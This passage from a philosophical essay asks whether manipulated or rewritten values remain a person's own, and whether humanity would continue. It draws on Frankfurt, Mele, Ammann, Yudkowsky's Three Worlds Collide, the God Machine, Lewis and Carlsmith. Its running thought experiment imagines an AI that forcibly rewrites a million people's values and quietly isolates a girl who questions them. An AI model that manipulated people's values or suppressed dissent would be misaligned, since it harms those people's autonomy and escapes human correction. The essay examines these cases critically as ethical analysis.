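The most difficult case for Frankfurt is another of Mele's, which Cyr (2018) retells in *Carving a Life from Legacy*. This Beth was petty and somewhat cruel at school, and worked for years to become the exceptionally sweet person she is now. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals as a boy but sometimes felt guilty, and he worked just as hard to get rid of the guilt. One night psychologists erase Beth's values and implant Chuck's, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but on reflection it fits everything she now values, so she decides that morality is a system for weaklings and kills him.

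Beth satisfies all of Frankfurt's requirements, yet many people find it hard to believe she acted freely. Her case is close to the moral version because she keeps her memories and loses her conscience. However, Chuck's values include a taste for killing, while the million are only indifferent.

Frankfurt accepted the conclusion. If a manipulator gives someone a new character, he replied, that person is responsible for what they do with it, because circumstances beyond our control shape all of us. Talbert defends him from the victim's point of view. Suppose the first Beth, the one with Ann's values, is so eager for success that she deliberately injures Ann to hold back Ann's research. If nobody may blame Beth, Ann has to treat the injury as if a wild animal had mauled her. But Beth thought about it calmly and decided that Ann's safety mattered less than her own career. Talbert also finds it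 absurd that Beth could go ten years without doing anything that deserves praise or blame. If she does become responsible again, people who believe in a historical condition need to explain how, since the implanted values will influence any later judgement she makes about them.

These are good reasons to think that people could resent what Beth does, but weaker reasons to think that her values are her own in the sense that matters for continuity. Talbert asks only how to respond to the woman who exists after the brainwashing, and sets aside whether she is still Beth. If the million left someone to starve, that person could blame them on these grounds and still believe that the AI had replaced what the million used to care about.

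Talbert also objects to Mele's view that Chuck is responsible because he had a large part in making himself what he is. Talbert replies that only someone who already found a killer's life attractive would set out to become a killer, and Chuck didn't choose to find it attractive. If responsibility requires having made oneself, Talbert sees no point at which we could stop looking further into Chuck's past.

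### Agents with no past

Believers in a historical condition also have to account for people who have no history. Mele's example is Athena, who comes into existence by magic as an adult with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, and who can drop any of them at will. He also imagines "minutelings". Scientists keep cloned bodies unconscious for years while exercising their muscles, then give each one a copy of a real person's entire psychology, including memories that are false for the clone. A minuteling wakes up, lives for at most a minute, and might have to make a serious moral decision in that time.

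If a person's values are her own only when she acquired them through her past choices, Athena has no values of her own. That seems wrong, because nobody has overridden anything in her. One could deny that she is possible, since on Donald Davidson's theory of thought, a being that came to exist as she did would have no thoughts. Mele doesn't want to rely on that theory and remains undecided about whether minutelings are responsible for what they do.

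His answer is to require only the absence of a bad history. He holds that someone is not morally responsible for an action if all of these are true:

1. For years, until manipulators intervened, the person's values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing.
2. The person was morally responsible for having those long-standing values.
3. Very recent manipulation, without the person's consent and through no fault of theirs, suddenly and radically changed the values and made the action attractive.
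4. Because of this change, the person either cannot bring themselves to act otherwise, much as Martin Luther said that he could do no other, or could do so only by drawing on values that the manipulation also produced and that are radically unlike the old ones.

The Beth who kills George meets all four conditions, and Athena meets none. This also partly answers Talbert's point about Chuck, because Mele doesn't require people to have made themselves from nothing. He thinks that if children ever become responsible for anything, they must begin by acting from a character they did nothing to earn. Beth is excused because somebody overturned a character she had built.

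### Bill and Dr. Z

Sripada tested why people think manipulation takes away free will. In his story, Bill calmly decides to kill Mrs. White, does so, and wholeheartedly approves afterwards. Half of 240 participants read that a scientist, Dr. Z, had taken Bill from an orphanage as an infant and arranged his upbringing so that he would grow up to kill her. The rest read that another family adopted Bill at the last minute and that he came to hate her by chance. In the first group, 36 per cent agreed that he killed her of his own free will, compared with 91 per cent in the second.

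Many who read about Dr. Z also believed that he had kept Bill ignorant, or that deep down Bill didn't want to kill anyone. These beliefs statistically explained the whole difference, so it may not show that people care where Bill's values came from. Another 120 people read the manipulation story with an extra paragraph explaining that Bill had learned about right and wrong, knew the truth about Mrs. White, and had hopes and dreams like anyone else. This time 66 per cent said that he acted of his own free will.

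Sripada concludes that people respond to the damage in Bill's mind, not to his lack of control over his origins. The statistical argument has the same weakness as the one in the dementia study, since people who had already decided to excuse Bill may have described him as ignorant to justify their decision. The extra paragraph is better evidence, because Sripada supplied the information himself. Still, 66 per cent is well below 91, and some participants may have cared about Bill's history for its own sake.

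It also seems to matter whether the manipulator intended the result. In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw told 78 people about a government that destroys its country's food stores and hungry workers who then raid a village, steal food and kill people. Participants blamed the workers less when the government had destroyed the food to provoke an attack (an average rating of 4.35) than when it had done so by accident (5.32), although the workers knew nothing of the plan. In a second study, with 334 people, the government always wanted the workers to attack a particular village. Participants blamed the workers slightly less for raiding that village (3.89) than for raiding a different one (4.27). Further experiments suggested that when an action matches someone else's plan, people see the planner as its cause.

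By analogy, people might blame the million less if the AI had made them indifferent to beatings on purpose than if their indifference were a side effect of a sedative. But the analogy is imperfect, because the government in the story changed the workers' circumstances, not their values. Some philosophers would also say it is a mistake to blame people less because someone intended the change. Talbert cites Nomy Arpaly, who asks why an evil person's influence should excuse Beth when a similar change from natural causes would not.

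### The first rewritten generation

On Frankfurt's view, most people in the moral and desire versions have values of their own, provided that the AI rewrote them consistently. A man who remembers campaigning against torture and now cares only about punctuality might notice the conflict, but he would probably conclude that he used to be foolish. The feeling version is harder to judge, because a woman who believes that the dead deserve mourning may stand calmly at her father's funeral and wish that she could grieve. She is like the addict who hates her craving, except that she hates the lack of a feeling. Frankfurt's test could therefore count her calm as foreign to her, without considering how it came about.

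Mele's four conditions fit the moral version best. If a man who was always kind, and had worked at it, now reports a neighbour for lateness, knowing that the neighbour will be beaten, he probably meets all four and isn't to blame. People in the desire version mostly fail the first condition, since even very ambitious people sometimes want a quiet day. Mele's earlier test still covers them, because the AI bypassed their judgement and left them unable to recover their ambitions.

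The third condition covers only "very recent" manipulation, so it does not apply to the same man thirty years later. By then he may have spent half his life as a keeper of the timetable, passed up chances to reconsider, and taught the timetable to his children.

### Children nobody altered

Suppose the AI rewrites the million once and never touches another mind. Their children learn the timetable at home, from parents who sincerely believe in it. The historical condition on persons doesn't apply to these children. They had no earlier values to erase, and nobody bypassed their judgement more than parents usually do when teaching a toddler. If learning a value before one can assess it made it foreign, nobody's first values would be their own.

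The same is true if the AI designs embryos that will grow up indifferent to beatings. Mele has a case like this too, which Cyr (2019) summarises in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*. The goddess Diana creates a fertilised egg, knowing that it will develop into an ordinary man, Ernie, who thirty years later will do something she wants done. Many people judge that Ernie isn't responsible for doing it. But Diana never tampers with him after creating the egg, so it is hard to say how he differs from anyone else whose nature and surroundings made them what they are.

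Cyr thinks everyone resembles Ernie in this respect. If people ever act freely, their first free action must come from a character they had no control over, because control over it would require an earlier free action. He illustrates this with Greg Egan's story "Reasons to Be Cheerful", in which a man with brain damage receives a network built from the brains of 4,000 dead men and then has to adjust his own tastes. The man worries that his choices aren't really his, but comes to think everyone has to make a life out of what they inherit. Cyr allows that manipulated people may be less free than others, just as a novice has less control over a tennis serve than an expert does.

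Michael McKenna has argued, about a similar pair of children, that the values a child starts with are "dumb luck", so how the child got them makes no difference to whether it is slightly responsible for its first moral actions. Mele thinks this conclusion may be hasty. He imagines that manipulators give Mickey, a very nice little boy, the values of a little rascal overnight. Mickey is too young to have long-standing values, so the four conditions don't excuse him. Mele still thinks it would be unfair to blame him for being nasty the next morning, partly because he had already helped in a small way to shape the values he lost. The children of the million have a weaker excuse than Mickey does, since they never had kinder values to lose.

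McKenna suggests that the content of a child's values is what matters, because some values are so objectionable that they impair moral agency. Mele agrees that a set of values might prevent someone from grasping moral reasons at all. This may be true of the children in the moral version, if they can never treat another person's pain as a reason. It is much less plausible for children who grow up wanting quiet days. But an objection to the content of the children's values would apply equally if they had acquired those values by chance, so it doesn't depend on the AI's involvement.

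### A historical condition on a lineage

The AI altered the people the children learned from, but not the children themselves. A historical condition could therefore apply to the lineage, under which a generation carries on humanity's values only if nobody replaced those values in the wrong way in an earlier generation. None of these philosophers proposes this, but Mele's conditions suggest what such a condition might look like. Over centuries, people came to condemn torture through argument and experience. An outsider then removed that condemnation overnight, without consent, and left nobody who could teach it to the young.

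A family's claim to a stolen painting is similar. The thief's granddaughter may have done nothing wrong, and her love of the painting is her own, but she has the painting because of a theft. Likewise, the timetable could be the children's own value even if humanity didn't hand it down to them.

Whether people's values are their own is a separate question from whether those people continue humanity. The case of Athena suggests that people can own their values without having any past. It may be enough that nothing bad happened in the process that gave them those values. But a population of Athenas created from nothing wouldn't continue humanity, however good their values were, because carrying something on also requires a connection to those who had it before.

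The difficulty is that history is full of bad steps. Conquerors have forced their religions on whole peoples, whose descendants now hold those religions sincerely. If one such step broke the lineage for ever, humanity's values would have ended long ago. But those peoples usually had dissenters, neighbours with other beliefs, and later generations who could reform what they inherited. It seems that a break can heal if descendants have a real chance to reconsider. The million's great-grandchildren might read the old books, argue about them for years, and then either give up the timetable or keep it for reasons of their own.

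To tell such a lineage from one shaped by ordinary upbringing, an observer would have to look at how a mother among the million came to care about punctuality, and at what happens if her son stops caring about it. Visiting her home wouldn't be enough, because she teaches him to be punctual much as other mothers teach honesty. Intention can't be the whole difference either, because parents and teachers also mean to produce certain values. In a passage on The Information Philosopher, Daniel Dennett points out that educators pursue their own ends when they try to make us reliable moral agents, and asks how to tell good education from propaganda and brainwashing. But ordinary parents can't control everyone their children will ever meet, and eventually they grow old and lose the argument or die, while the AI that holds the million may do neither.

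### Three ways to fall in love with jazz

The AI researcher Nora Ammann has tried to say which causes of value change are acceptable. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that only some changes to them are legitimate, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence how they change. For Ammann, the legitimacy of a change depends on the process that produced it, not on whether the new values are good.

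Ammann's main examples are about jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully and going to concerts until he loves it. This is close to what Callard calls aspiration. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley, who had no opinion about jazz, becomes obsessed with it after a recommendation system keeps suggesting jazz videos. Daniel's change seems legitimate and Elsa's does not, although both end up loving the same music. Finley's case is unclear. Nobody forced Finley to watch the videos, but the company designed the system for its own profit, and such systems can exploit compulsive habits.

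For Ammann, the main difference is how far people direct the process themselves and whether they can slow, stop or reverse it. All three rewritings of the million fail this test, since they happen overnight and by force. One objection is that a person might reasonably want a change that can't be stopped halfway, just as it might be dangerous to stop in the middle of a rope bridge. Ammann takes this objection seriously, but is wary of letting anyone justify a change by claiming that a wiser version of the person would accept it. The test would even rule out pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button worked through a process that was legitimate for each person. Ammann thinks it is worth giving up some good changes to avoid much worse ones.

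Children are a problem for this account too, because an infant can't direct its own upbringing. Ammann sees the proposal as a starting point and wants to check it against parenting and education. The second half of the test is easier to apply to the million's children, because they may one day be able to turn back even though they didn't choose where they started.

Ammann also counts it as a failure if an AI prevents legitimate change. An AI could do this to the million it never altered, by shielding them from every new idea, and to children whose minds it has never altered. Suppose a girl in the moral version finds a book about the abolition of torture and begins to ask why nobody minds the beatings. The AI could keep her questions from spreading, without punishing her or altering her mind, by moving her to another dormitory each time somebody started to listen.

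## Changes meant as improvements

The dean had Beth brainwashed because he wanted more philosophy out of his department. It is harder to say what is wrong when a stronger party changes people for their own good. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), aliens who love humanity decide to rid it of pain. Yudkowsky wrote the story to illustrate points about rational conduct and the nature of morality. He later warned, with Soares, that an AI might keep humans but edit them.

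### What the Superhappies propose

A human spaceship meets two alien ships at an exploding star. One belongs to the Babyeaters, a crystalline species that eats most of its own children. The children are conscious and take days to die, which horrifies the humans. The other ship belongs to the Superhappies, a far more advanced species that has rid itself of bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. Human life horrifies the Superhappies in much the same way.

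In the chapter *Three Worlds Decide*, the Superhappies propose that all three species change. Humans would lose the same kinds of distress and gain a new emotion meant to deepen love. The Superhappies would learn to take pleasure in more complicated things, make art that humans enjoy and acquire a sense of humour. The Babyeaters would eat their young only before the young become conscious. To compensate them, humans and Superhappies would start producing extra infants and eating most of them at that stage.

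The Superhappies argue from what humans already accept. People prefer less pain to more, and the Superhappies feel other creatures' suffering as their own, so human pain hurts them too. In the chapter *The Super Happy People*, the human commander, Akon, suggests that they must also find some pain worth having, since without painful sympathy they would be less the sort of people they want to be. Their spokeswoman denies this. She says her species has a general ability to feel what others feel, and would replace the pain with a painless urge to help if it ever met a species it couldn't repair. Akon protests that humans have chosen to live as they do. "That matters less to our values than to yours," she replies. The Superhappies also argue that human children haven't chosen this life, and that children in pain don't reflect on its meaning but only want it to stop.

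The point about children is hard to answer. Like the children of the rewritten million, they have no considered values for anyone to respect, and adults who keep pain on their behalf are choosing for them just as the aliens would be. But a toddler who cries is asking for this pain to end, not to lose the ability to feel pain, and toddlers also cry over things that are good for them, such as going to bed. One reader of *Three Worlds Decide* suggested a compromise in which people would be born with pain switched off and could switch it on later.

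### Fifteen billion lives

Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In "Last Tears", humanity accepts the bargain and the change goes ahead. In "Sacrificial Fire", the ship's Confessor, an officer who may sedate anyone aboard who loses their mind, sedates Akon, who is sane but would keep his word to the aliens. The crew then fly back to Huygens, the human colony that the aliens would have to pass through to reach Earth, and blow up its sun. Most of the colony's fifteen billion people, who have less than four hours to leave, die along with the crew. The Superhappies can still rescue the Babyeaters' children, but they can no longer reach the rest of humanity. The pilot's last message to the species is "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!" Yudkowsky had told readers that this would count as the true ending only if one of them thought of it first, which one of them did.

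Many readers preferred the ending in which humans give in. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, an anonymous essay on a fan wiki, tries to explain why. The Superhappies have friends, create things and explore the universe. People who dread a life without pain often picture *wireheading* instead, which means stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly, so that someone sits around happily and does nothing else. The essay concedes that one might rather be Socrates dissatisfied than a pig satisfied, but argues that it is much harder to defend choosing Socrates dissatisfied over Archimedes satisfied.

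Another reader, commenting on *The Super Happy People*, asked why anyone would keep children suffering. The reader argued that the Superhappies should be open to a good reason, such as children needing some pain to learn, because they care about learning too. If the Superhappies heard the reason and still preferred painless children, the reader thought humans would probably come to agree with them. Others would have accepted the change on conditions, such as a guarantee that losing pain wouldn't harm the rest of human development. Even eating infants, though revolting, might harm nobody, since the infants would never have been conscious.

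Some readers thought the bargain much less fair than Akon did. They thought alien jokes were too little in return for a change to human nature. When the Babyeaters refused the offer, the Superhappies destroyed the Babyeaters' ship and set out to change the species by force. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Normal Ending*, a later discussion of "Last Tears", added that a species so concerned about happiness should have left people a way out, because having no acceptable choice can drive humans to suicide.

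Two readers of *Three Worlds Decide*, Dmitriy and Chris, disagreed about whether the change would kill people. Dmitriy said that a procedure that made him a completely different person would be murder, even if the new person was in perfect health, and that doing this to a whole species would be genocide. Chris agreed that a large enough change to a mind kills someone, but thought that genocide is horrific because of the murders, and that a group merely losing its distinguishing features is not that kind of crime. A third reader asked Dmitriy whether the procedure would also be a birth.

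"Completely different" seems too strong for what the Superhappies propose. People would lose pain and embarrassment and gain a desire to eat infants, but they would keep their memories, consciences, ambitions and loves. Apart from the desire to eat infants, they would have changed less than the million in any of the three versions. Akon expects them to be only slightly less than human, because they would still have art, stories and love.

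The change might not stop there. One reader doubted that anybody can alter a single human characteristic without changing the whole person. Embarrassment helps keep people from behaving badly, and it is hard to imagine falling in love without any risk of heartbreak. If the aliens had to correct each side effect with a further change, the resulting people might resemble Superhappies who kept a few human customs.

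*Interlude with the Confessor* reveals that the humans in the story have already changed some of their own values and now find nonconsensual sex acceptable. One reader took this as a hint of how abhorrent an altered value looks from outside, and thought readers should feel the same about what the Superhappies want to do. Another reader had never found the Superhappies so abhorrent. The crew therefore sacrifice fifteen billion people to protect values that their own ancestors might have fought against.

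### The God Machine

The Superhappies would alter everybody, whether or not they had done anything wrong. Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, imagine a much narrower intervention. A powerful computer monitors everyone's thoughts but acts only when someone is about to commit a grave wrong, such as murder. It then alters the intention, and the would-be murderer believes he has simply changed his mind. The machine ignores small lies and petty cheating.

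The philosopher John Harris objects that people need the "freedom to fall", an idea he takes from Milton's *Paradise Lost*. According to *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, Harris thinks that both autonomy and virtue depend on this freedom, though he is not consistent about why it matters. Roughly, if you couldn't have done wrong, you deserve no credit for doing right. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) argued that the only reliable ways to make people better are to improve their general ability to think and to use old methods such as upbringing and education. In *Moral Blindness*, a reply to Persson and Savulescu, Harris (2016) asks whether anything can properly count as moral enhancement if it prevents people from autonomously choosing to try to be good.

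In a passage quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, Savulescu and Persson answer that the law already forbids serious crime, so the machine only makes impossible what nobody was free to do anyway. They add that if this is a loss, the absence of victims outweighs it. They also draw on Frankfurt's argument about a device that would have stopped you from choosing otherwise. If you chose well without its help, it seems that you acted freely, even though you had no alternative. Most people never try to murder anyone, so the machine would never intervene in their choices, and they would be as free as people in Frankfurt's example.

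The comparison with the law is weak, because a law against murder still leaves people to decide whether to obey it. The argument about victims is much better. It is hard to explain to a victim's family why the murderer's freedom to kill was worth more than her life. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) argues that people under the God Machine would keep extensive freedom and that preventing harm justifies taking away the rest. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu, 2011) argues that people can now wipe out life on Earth, and that moral education alone is probably not enough to ensure that nobody does. If so, a God Machine might be what allows humanity to survive.

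In *Enharrisment*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) concede to Harris that the God Machine undermines freedom. They therefore don't count it as moral enhancement, which they think need not undermine freedom. The God Machine also doesn't meet the philosopher Thomas Douglas's definition, which requires a moral enhancement to leave someone with better motives. A person whose actions a machine has blocked may be as malicious as before.

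This limitation is an advantage if the aim is to keep humanity's values intact. Suppose the AI ran a God Machine over the million people whose values it had left alone. Nearly all of them would live their whole lives without an intervention and would go on hating cruelty for their own reasons. If a man intended to kill his brother, the machine would remove that intention and leave him believing that he had made the decision himself. It would bypass his judgement, as the brainwashers bypassed Beth's, but he would keep his other values and could still condemn what he had been about to do.

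In *Better living through chemistry*, Robert Sparrow argues that the machine would leave people unfree even if it intervened only when they chose to act immorally. He relies on Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, on which people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if it is never used. On this view, limiting the machine to grave wrongs doesn't help, because somebody decides what counts as a grave wrong and could change the definition. A machine that blocks murder this year could block desertion or blasphemy the next, and the people it stopped would think they had changed their own minds.

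### Warmth and depth

Neither the Superhappies nor the God Machine would take away anyone's capacity to love. The psychologist Nick Haslam's *Dehumanization* (2006), a review of research on how people deny one another's humanity, suggests why that capacity might matter so much to whether people seem human. It distinguishes two senses of humanness. The first covers traits that people think set humans apart from animals, including refinement, self-control, rationality and moral sensibility. The second covers traits that they think set humans apart from machines, including emotional responsiveness, warmth, openness, individuality and depth. People see those they deny the first set of traits as coarse and childish, like animals, and those they deny the second as cold, rigid and interchangeable, like robots.

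The people in the feeling version have almost everything that separates humans from animals. They reason well, behave politely and know that cruelty is wrong. But they attend a friend's funeral as calmly as a meeting, and a dog that searches the house for its dead owner might seem more human than they do in this respect. By contrast, the victims of Finneron-Burns's virus can't reason but might still cling to each other when frightened.

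The same distinction applies to the desire version. If everybody wants quiet days and the same small tasks, they may come to seem passive and interchangeable, even if they are affectionate. In the moral version, people have lost the moral sensibility used to distinguish humans from animals, and most observers would also find their indifference to a beating cold.

Haslam was describing a common way of wronging people, not proposing these traits as a test that a population must pass to count as human. People can also feel more than they show. Parkinson's disease, for example, can stiffen the facial muscles so much that someone who is deeply moved looks bored. An outsider who visited the million would need to know that they felt as calm as they looked before concluding that they had lost anything.

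### The case for abolishing suffering

In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the philosopher David Pearce argues that we should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. Natural selection gave us pain and misery because they helped our ancestors pass on their genes, which is no reason to think they are good for us, and we already refuse to have surgery without an anaesthetic. Pearce answers the objection that pain warns us of damage by arguing that a warning only has to feel different from the experiences around it. He thinks people could live on "gradients of bliss". Touching a hot stove would feel much less wonderful to them than touching cool water, and they would still pull their hand away.

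Pearce also separates how happy people are from what they care about. If an intervention raised everyone's mood by the same amount, a woman who prefers Mozart to Wagner would still prefer Mozart, and would love the same people as before. His proposal is therefore quite unlike the desire and feeling versions. It might even restore some of what Haslam's second sense of humanness includes. Severe depression can leave people unable to enjoy their children's company or take an interest in anything, and those who recover often seem more like themselves.

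In 2019, doctors described Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher who has rare genetic mutations and has felt almost no pain or anxiety. She is also forgetful, and has sometimes noticed that she was burning herself only when she smelled it. A single case can't show how a whole species would fare, but hers is some evidence that a person can lead a recognisably human life without ordinary amounts of pain and fear.

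Grief is harder to fit into Pearce's scheme. Suppose a woman's husband dies and her mood falls from ecstasy to mere delight. She misses him, keeps his letters and desperately wants him back. Pearce could say that her grief is the drop in her mood, and that falling further, into misery, would add nothing of value. Someone else might say that delight is the wrong response to his death, however much happier she was before. The engineer in Yudkowsky's story seems to take the second view. He has helped to destroy his home planet, and he is so distressed as he waits for the blast that a colleague suggests he be sedated. He refuses, reasoning that if hurting were so terrible, the Superhappies would be right.

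Both answers are reasonable. If grief is mainly a matter of what people miss and what they would give to have it back, the widow still grieves, and a humanity of people like her would have lost little. But if grief has to hurt, Pearce would be removing something humans have done for each other for as long as they have buried their dead.

### Pills for kindness

Many people resist changes they themselves would call improvements. In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin (2008) asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to enhance various abilities and traits. Participants were much less willing to enhance traits they saw as fundamental to who they are than traits such as memory, and were especially reluctant to enhance empathy and kindness.

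This fits Strohminger and Nichols's findings, since the traits people least want to enhance are among those whose loss they think would change someone most. It also suggests that the evidence that improvement seems less of a break than deterioration needs qualifying. People may say that a stranger who has become kinder has revealed his true self, but they don't want to take a pill that would make them kinder.

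But they could have other reasons to refuse. Most people think they are kind enough already, and they might worry about being exploited if they became much kinder than their neighbours. An AI that made everyone kinder at once would remove the worry about exploitation. Reluctance to take a pill is therefore only indirect evidence that people think a kinder humanity would be a different one.

People were also more willing to enhance fundamental traits when an advertisement described the drug as helping them be who they are, rather than more than who they are. If an AI asked the million for permission, more of them would probably agree if it offered to release their natural compassion than if it offered to increase it, even if the drug was the same.

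### Too much grief or too little

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord designed a way to check whether such reluctance is more than a preference for whatever already exists. Their *reversal test*, from a 2006 paper of that name, applies to any quantity that could go up or down. If someone thinks increasing it would be bad, the test is to ask whether decreasing it would also be bad. If they think both would be bad, they are claiming that the present level is at least close to the best one available, and they should explain why. If they can't, we have reason to suspect that they are biased towards the status quo.

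People who would refuse to become kinder have trouble with this test. Almost nobody thinks it would be good if everyone became less kind, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humanity already had exactly the right amount of kindness. The capacity for grief seems different. Having less of it seems a loss, for the reasons that make the feeling version disturbing, but having more doesn't seem a gain. If every bereaved parent grieved twice as deeply and for twice as long, surviving children would go without care, and the dead would be no better off.

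So anyone who defends grief has to explain why the present level is right. Evolution isn't a good explanation, because grief may be only a side effect of attachment, and in any case our feelings were adapted to a world in which many children died young. Tampering with feelings that nobody fully understands is dangerous, which is a good reason for humans to be careful, but that reason wouldn't apply to a superintelligence that understood them perfectly.

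A more promising explanation is that grief has to be strong enough to register how much someone mattered, but weak enough for the bereaved to go on living and looking after others. The best level would then lie somewhere between too little and too much, though this doesn't show that we are at it. People differ enormously in how they grieve, and some remain unable to work or care for their families years after a death. The explanation supports a range of grief, so it would justify an AI helping people at the painful end of that range, but not eliminating grief in all million people.

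Bostrom and Ord also have a stricter version, the *double reversal test*. Suppose a chemical in the water is about to dull everyone's grief, and doctors prevent this with a permanent treatment that strengthens grief by the same amount. Years later the chemical disappears, and the treatment would now make people grieve much more than we do. Should the doctors reverse it? Bostrom and Ord discuss the same case with intelligence, where it would seem absurd to make people less intelligent just to return them to the old level. Few people would want to go back with kindness, either. With grief, most of us probably would, because the stronger grief would do more harm and honour the dead no better, not because we are used to the old level.

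The test concerns whether a change would be good or bad, not whether humanity continues. Someone can say that people with twice our grief would be as unlike us as people with half of it, without having to show that our level is best. This isn't bias, because a change in either direction makes people less like us. But this person can't then use the unlikeness as evidence that either change would be for the worse. The crew who destroyed Huygens needed to be right both that people without pain would no longer be humanity in the sense they cared about, and that preventing this was worth the lives of fifteen billion people who might have been glad of the change.

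## The Conditioners and ordinary change between generations

An AI that decides which questions a child's friends will hear would have more control over the child's values than any parent has ever had. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the novelist and literary scholar C. S. Lewis considered what would happen if people gained such control over everyone born after them. He concluded that humanity would, in an important sense, be over, even if the people who came later were happy.

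### Lewis's argument

Lewis starts with technology. He thinks that what people call humanity's growing power over nature is really the power of some people over others. Whoever owns an aeroplane can refuse to carry you or bomb you. Contraception gives living people power over those not yet born, especially if they use it to breed selectively.

Lewis then considers whole generations, each of which shapes the next and weakens the hold of its predecessors by rebelling against tradition. If one generation learned, through eugenics and a perfected psychology, to make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone who lived later would be subject to its choices. They might own wonderful machines, but the earlier generation would have already decided what they wanted to do with them. Even within that earlier generation, a few hundred people, whom Lewis calls the Conditioners, would hold the real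 power.

Parents and teachers have always tried to shape the young, but Lewis sees two differences. First, the Conditioners would succeed. John Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no talent for poetry, and Lewis thanks stubborn mothers, nurses and children for the failure of such plans. Second, teachers used to believe that morality bound them as much as their pupils. Lewis calls this shared morality the *Tao* and thinks that cultures everywhere have recognised it. He compares a Roman father who told his son that it was sweet and fitting to die for his country, and believed it himself, to an old bird teaching a young one to fly. A father who only finds it useful for sons to believe this is more like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about.

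Finally, Lewis asks how the Conditioners would choose. They can produce any kind of conscience, so they have to decide whether people should keep the present kind. They can't appeal to duty, because the feeling of duty is part of what they are deciding. Once they reject every moral standard, they can only follow their impulses, which depend on things like heredity, digestion and the weather. Nature then rules the Conditioners, and through them everybody else. Lewis writes that the people they produce "are not men at all: they are artefacts."

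### Does it need an objective morality?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks people alive today could end up in a position like the Conditioners', because superintelligence might let a few of them fix the values of the future. But he disputes much of the argument. In *On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith (2024) accepts that new tools often give some people new ways to dominate others, but denies that all influence is domination. Selling someone a plane ticket gives them another option, while bombing them takes options away.

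Carlsmith also rejects the idea that later people are less free because earlier people chose their values. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create someone who cares only about paperclips. You divert it to another button, which creates someone who loves joy and is glad to exist. You give this person a machine that can make either joy or paperclips, knowing which they will choose. He thinks this person chooses as freely as anyone does. If you hadn't influenced what they were like, blind causes would have. Lewis was a Christian and presumably didn't think that God enslaves people by giving them a particular nature.

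Breaking into a paperclip-lover's house at night and altering her brain is quite different from creating a person who loves joy, because the paperclip-lover already has wishes about what happens to her. The AI did something like this break-in to the million survivors, but not to their children, who resemble the person created to love joy. The charge of enslavement therefore fits the first generation better than the later ones Lewis was mainly worried about. But Carlsmith doesn't think creating people with chosen values is always innocent. A dictator who filled the future with happy, loyal copies of himself might still be a tyrant, even if he overrode nobody's wishes.

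Lewis believed that without objective values, every attempt to shape other people's values is tyranny. Carlsmith points out that even if this were true, it wouldn't be evidence that objective values exist. If there were no objective values, it would also make the Roman father a tyrant, along with every other parent, artist and friend who influences what someone cares about. But Carlsmith concedes a difficulty for people who deny objective morality. They can say it is acceptable to help others see what follows from values they already hold, but a small child has few settled values to start from.

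Carlsmith's solution is to rely on norms that most of us already accept. It matters whether people agree to an influence, understand it, and can walk away from it. The method matters too. He is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons. We would still need these norms if morality were objective, because being right about values wouldn't entitle anyone to force them on other people.

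Carlsmith allows exceptions. If a Nazi is about to kill five children, and you can stop him only with a dart that permanently makes him kind, Carlsmith thinks you may shoot. The shot is justified because the Nazi is about to commit murder, not because his values differ from yours. By the same reasoning, a rescuer might be justified in altering a man in the moral version who was about to have a neighbour beaten for lateness, if nothing gentler would stop him. This reasoning would not justify altering people who only want quiet days.

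Lewis's contrast between old birds and poultry-keepers is useful even without his belief in objective values. If the AI taught the million to love the timetable because punctual people are less trouble, it was acting as a poultry-keeper. A mother among them who teaches her son to be punctual is acting as an old bird, because she believes in punctuality herself, even though she got that belief from a poultry-keeper. But sincerity alone doesn't make an influence acceptable. The Superhappies sincerely believed that life without pain was better, and they were ready to impose it by force.

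The last step of the argument is weak for human Conditioners. Carlsmith imagines people who can rewrite their own values asking whether to start loving cruelty. They can refuse, because they would then create a crueller world, which they don't want. They are judging by their present values, and Carlsmith sees nothing confused in that. Lewis's conclusion fits an AI better. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that training gives AIs preferences nobody intended, the million may care about the timetable because of some accident of training, much as Lewis feared that digestion and the weather would determine what people valued.

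### Descendants who would differ from us anyway

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people who fear the values of AIs are largely afraid of the future in general. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future* (2023), he assumes that human cultures can take very different forms, that they have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, roughly in step with technology and the economy, and that the pace of technological and economic change will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, our descendants will soon have values very unlike ours, whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson pointed out that faster change makes overlapping generations differ more, so older people must live alongside younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike. He doesn't dismiss every fear of AI, but in *What Are Reasonable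 AI Fears?* he attributes part of the reaction to "simply fear of change".

Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, uses this point against Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that nobody can predict what a mind will want once it leaves the conditions that shaped it. Hanson replies that this argument proves too much, because it applies to any descendants changed by training or selection. Some people objected that AIs would change faster than human descendants. He answered that culture can change quickly too, and that the number of events people live through during the change matters more than clock time. But by that measure, the rewriting of the million is as abrupt as a change can be, since they live through no events between their old values and their new ones.

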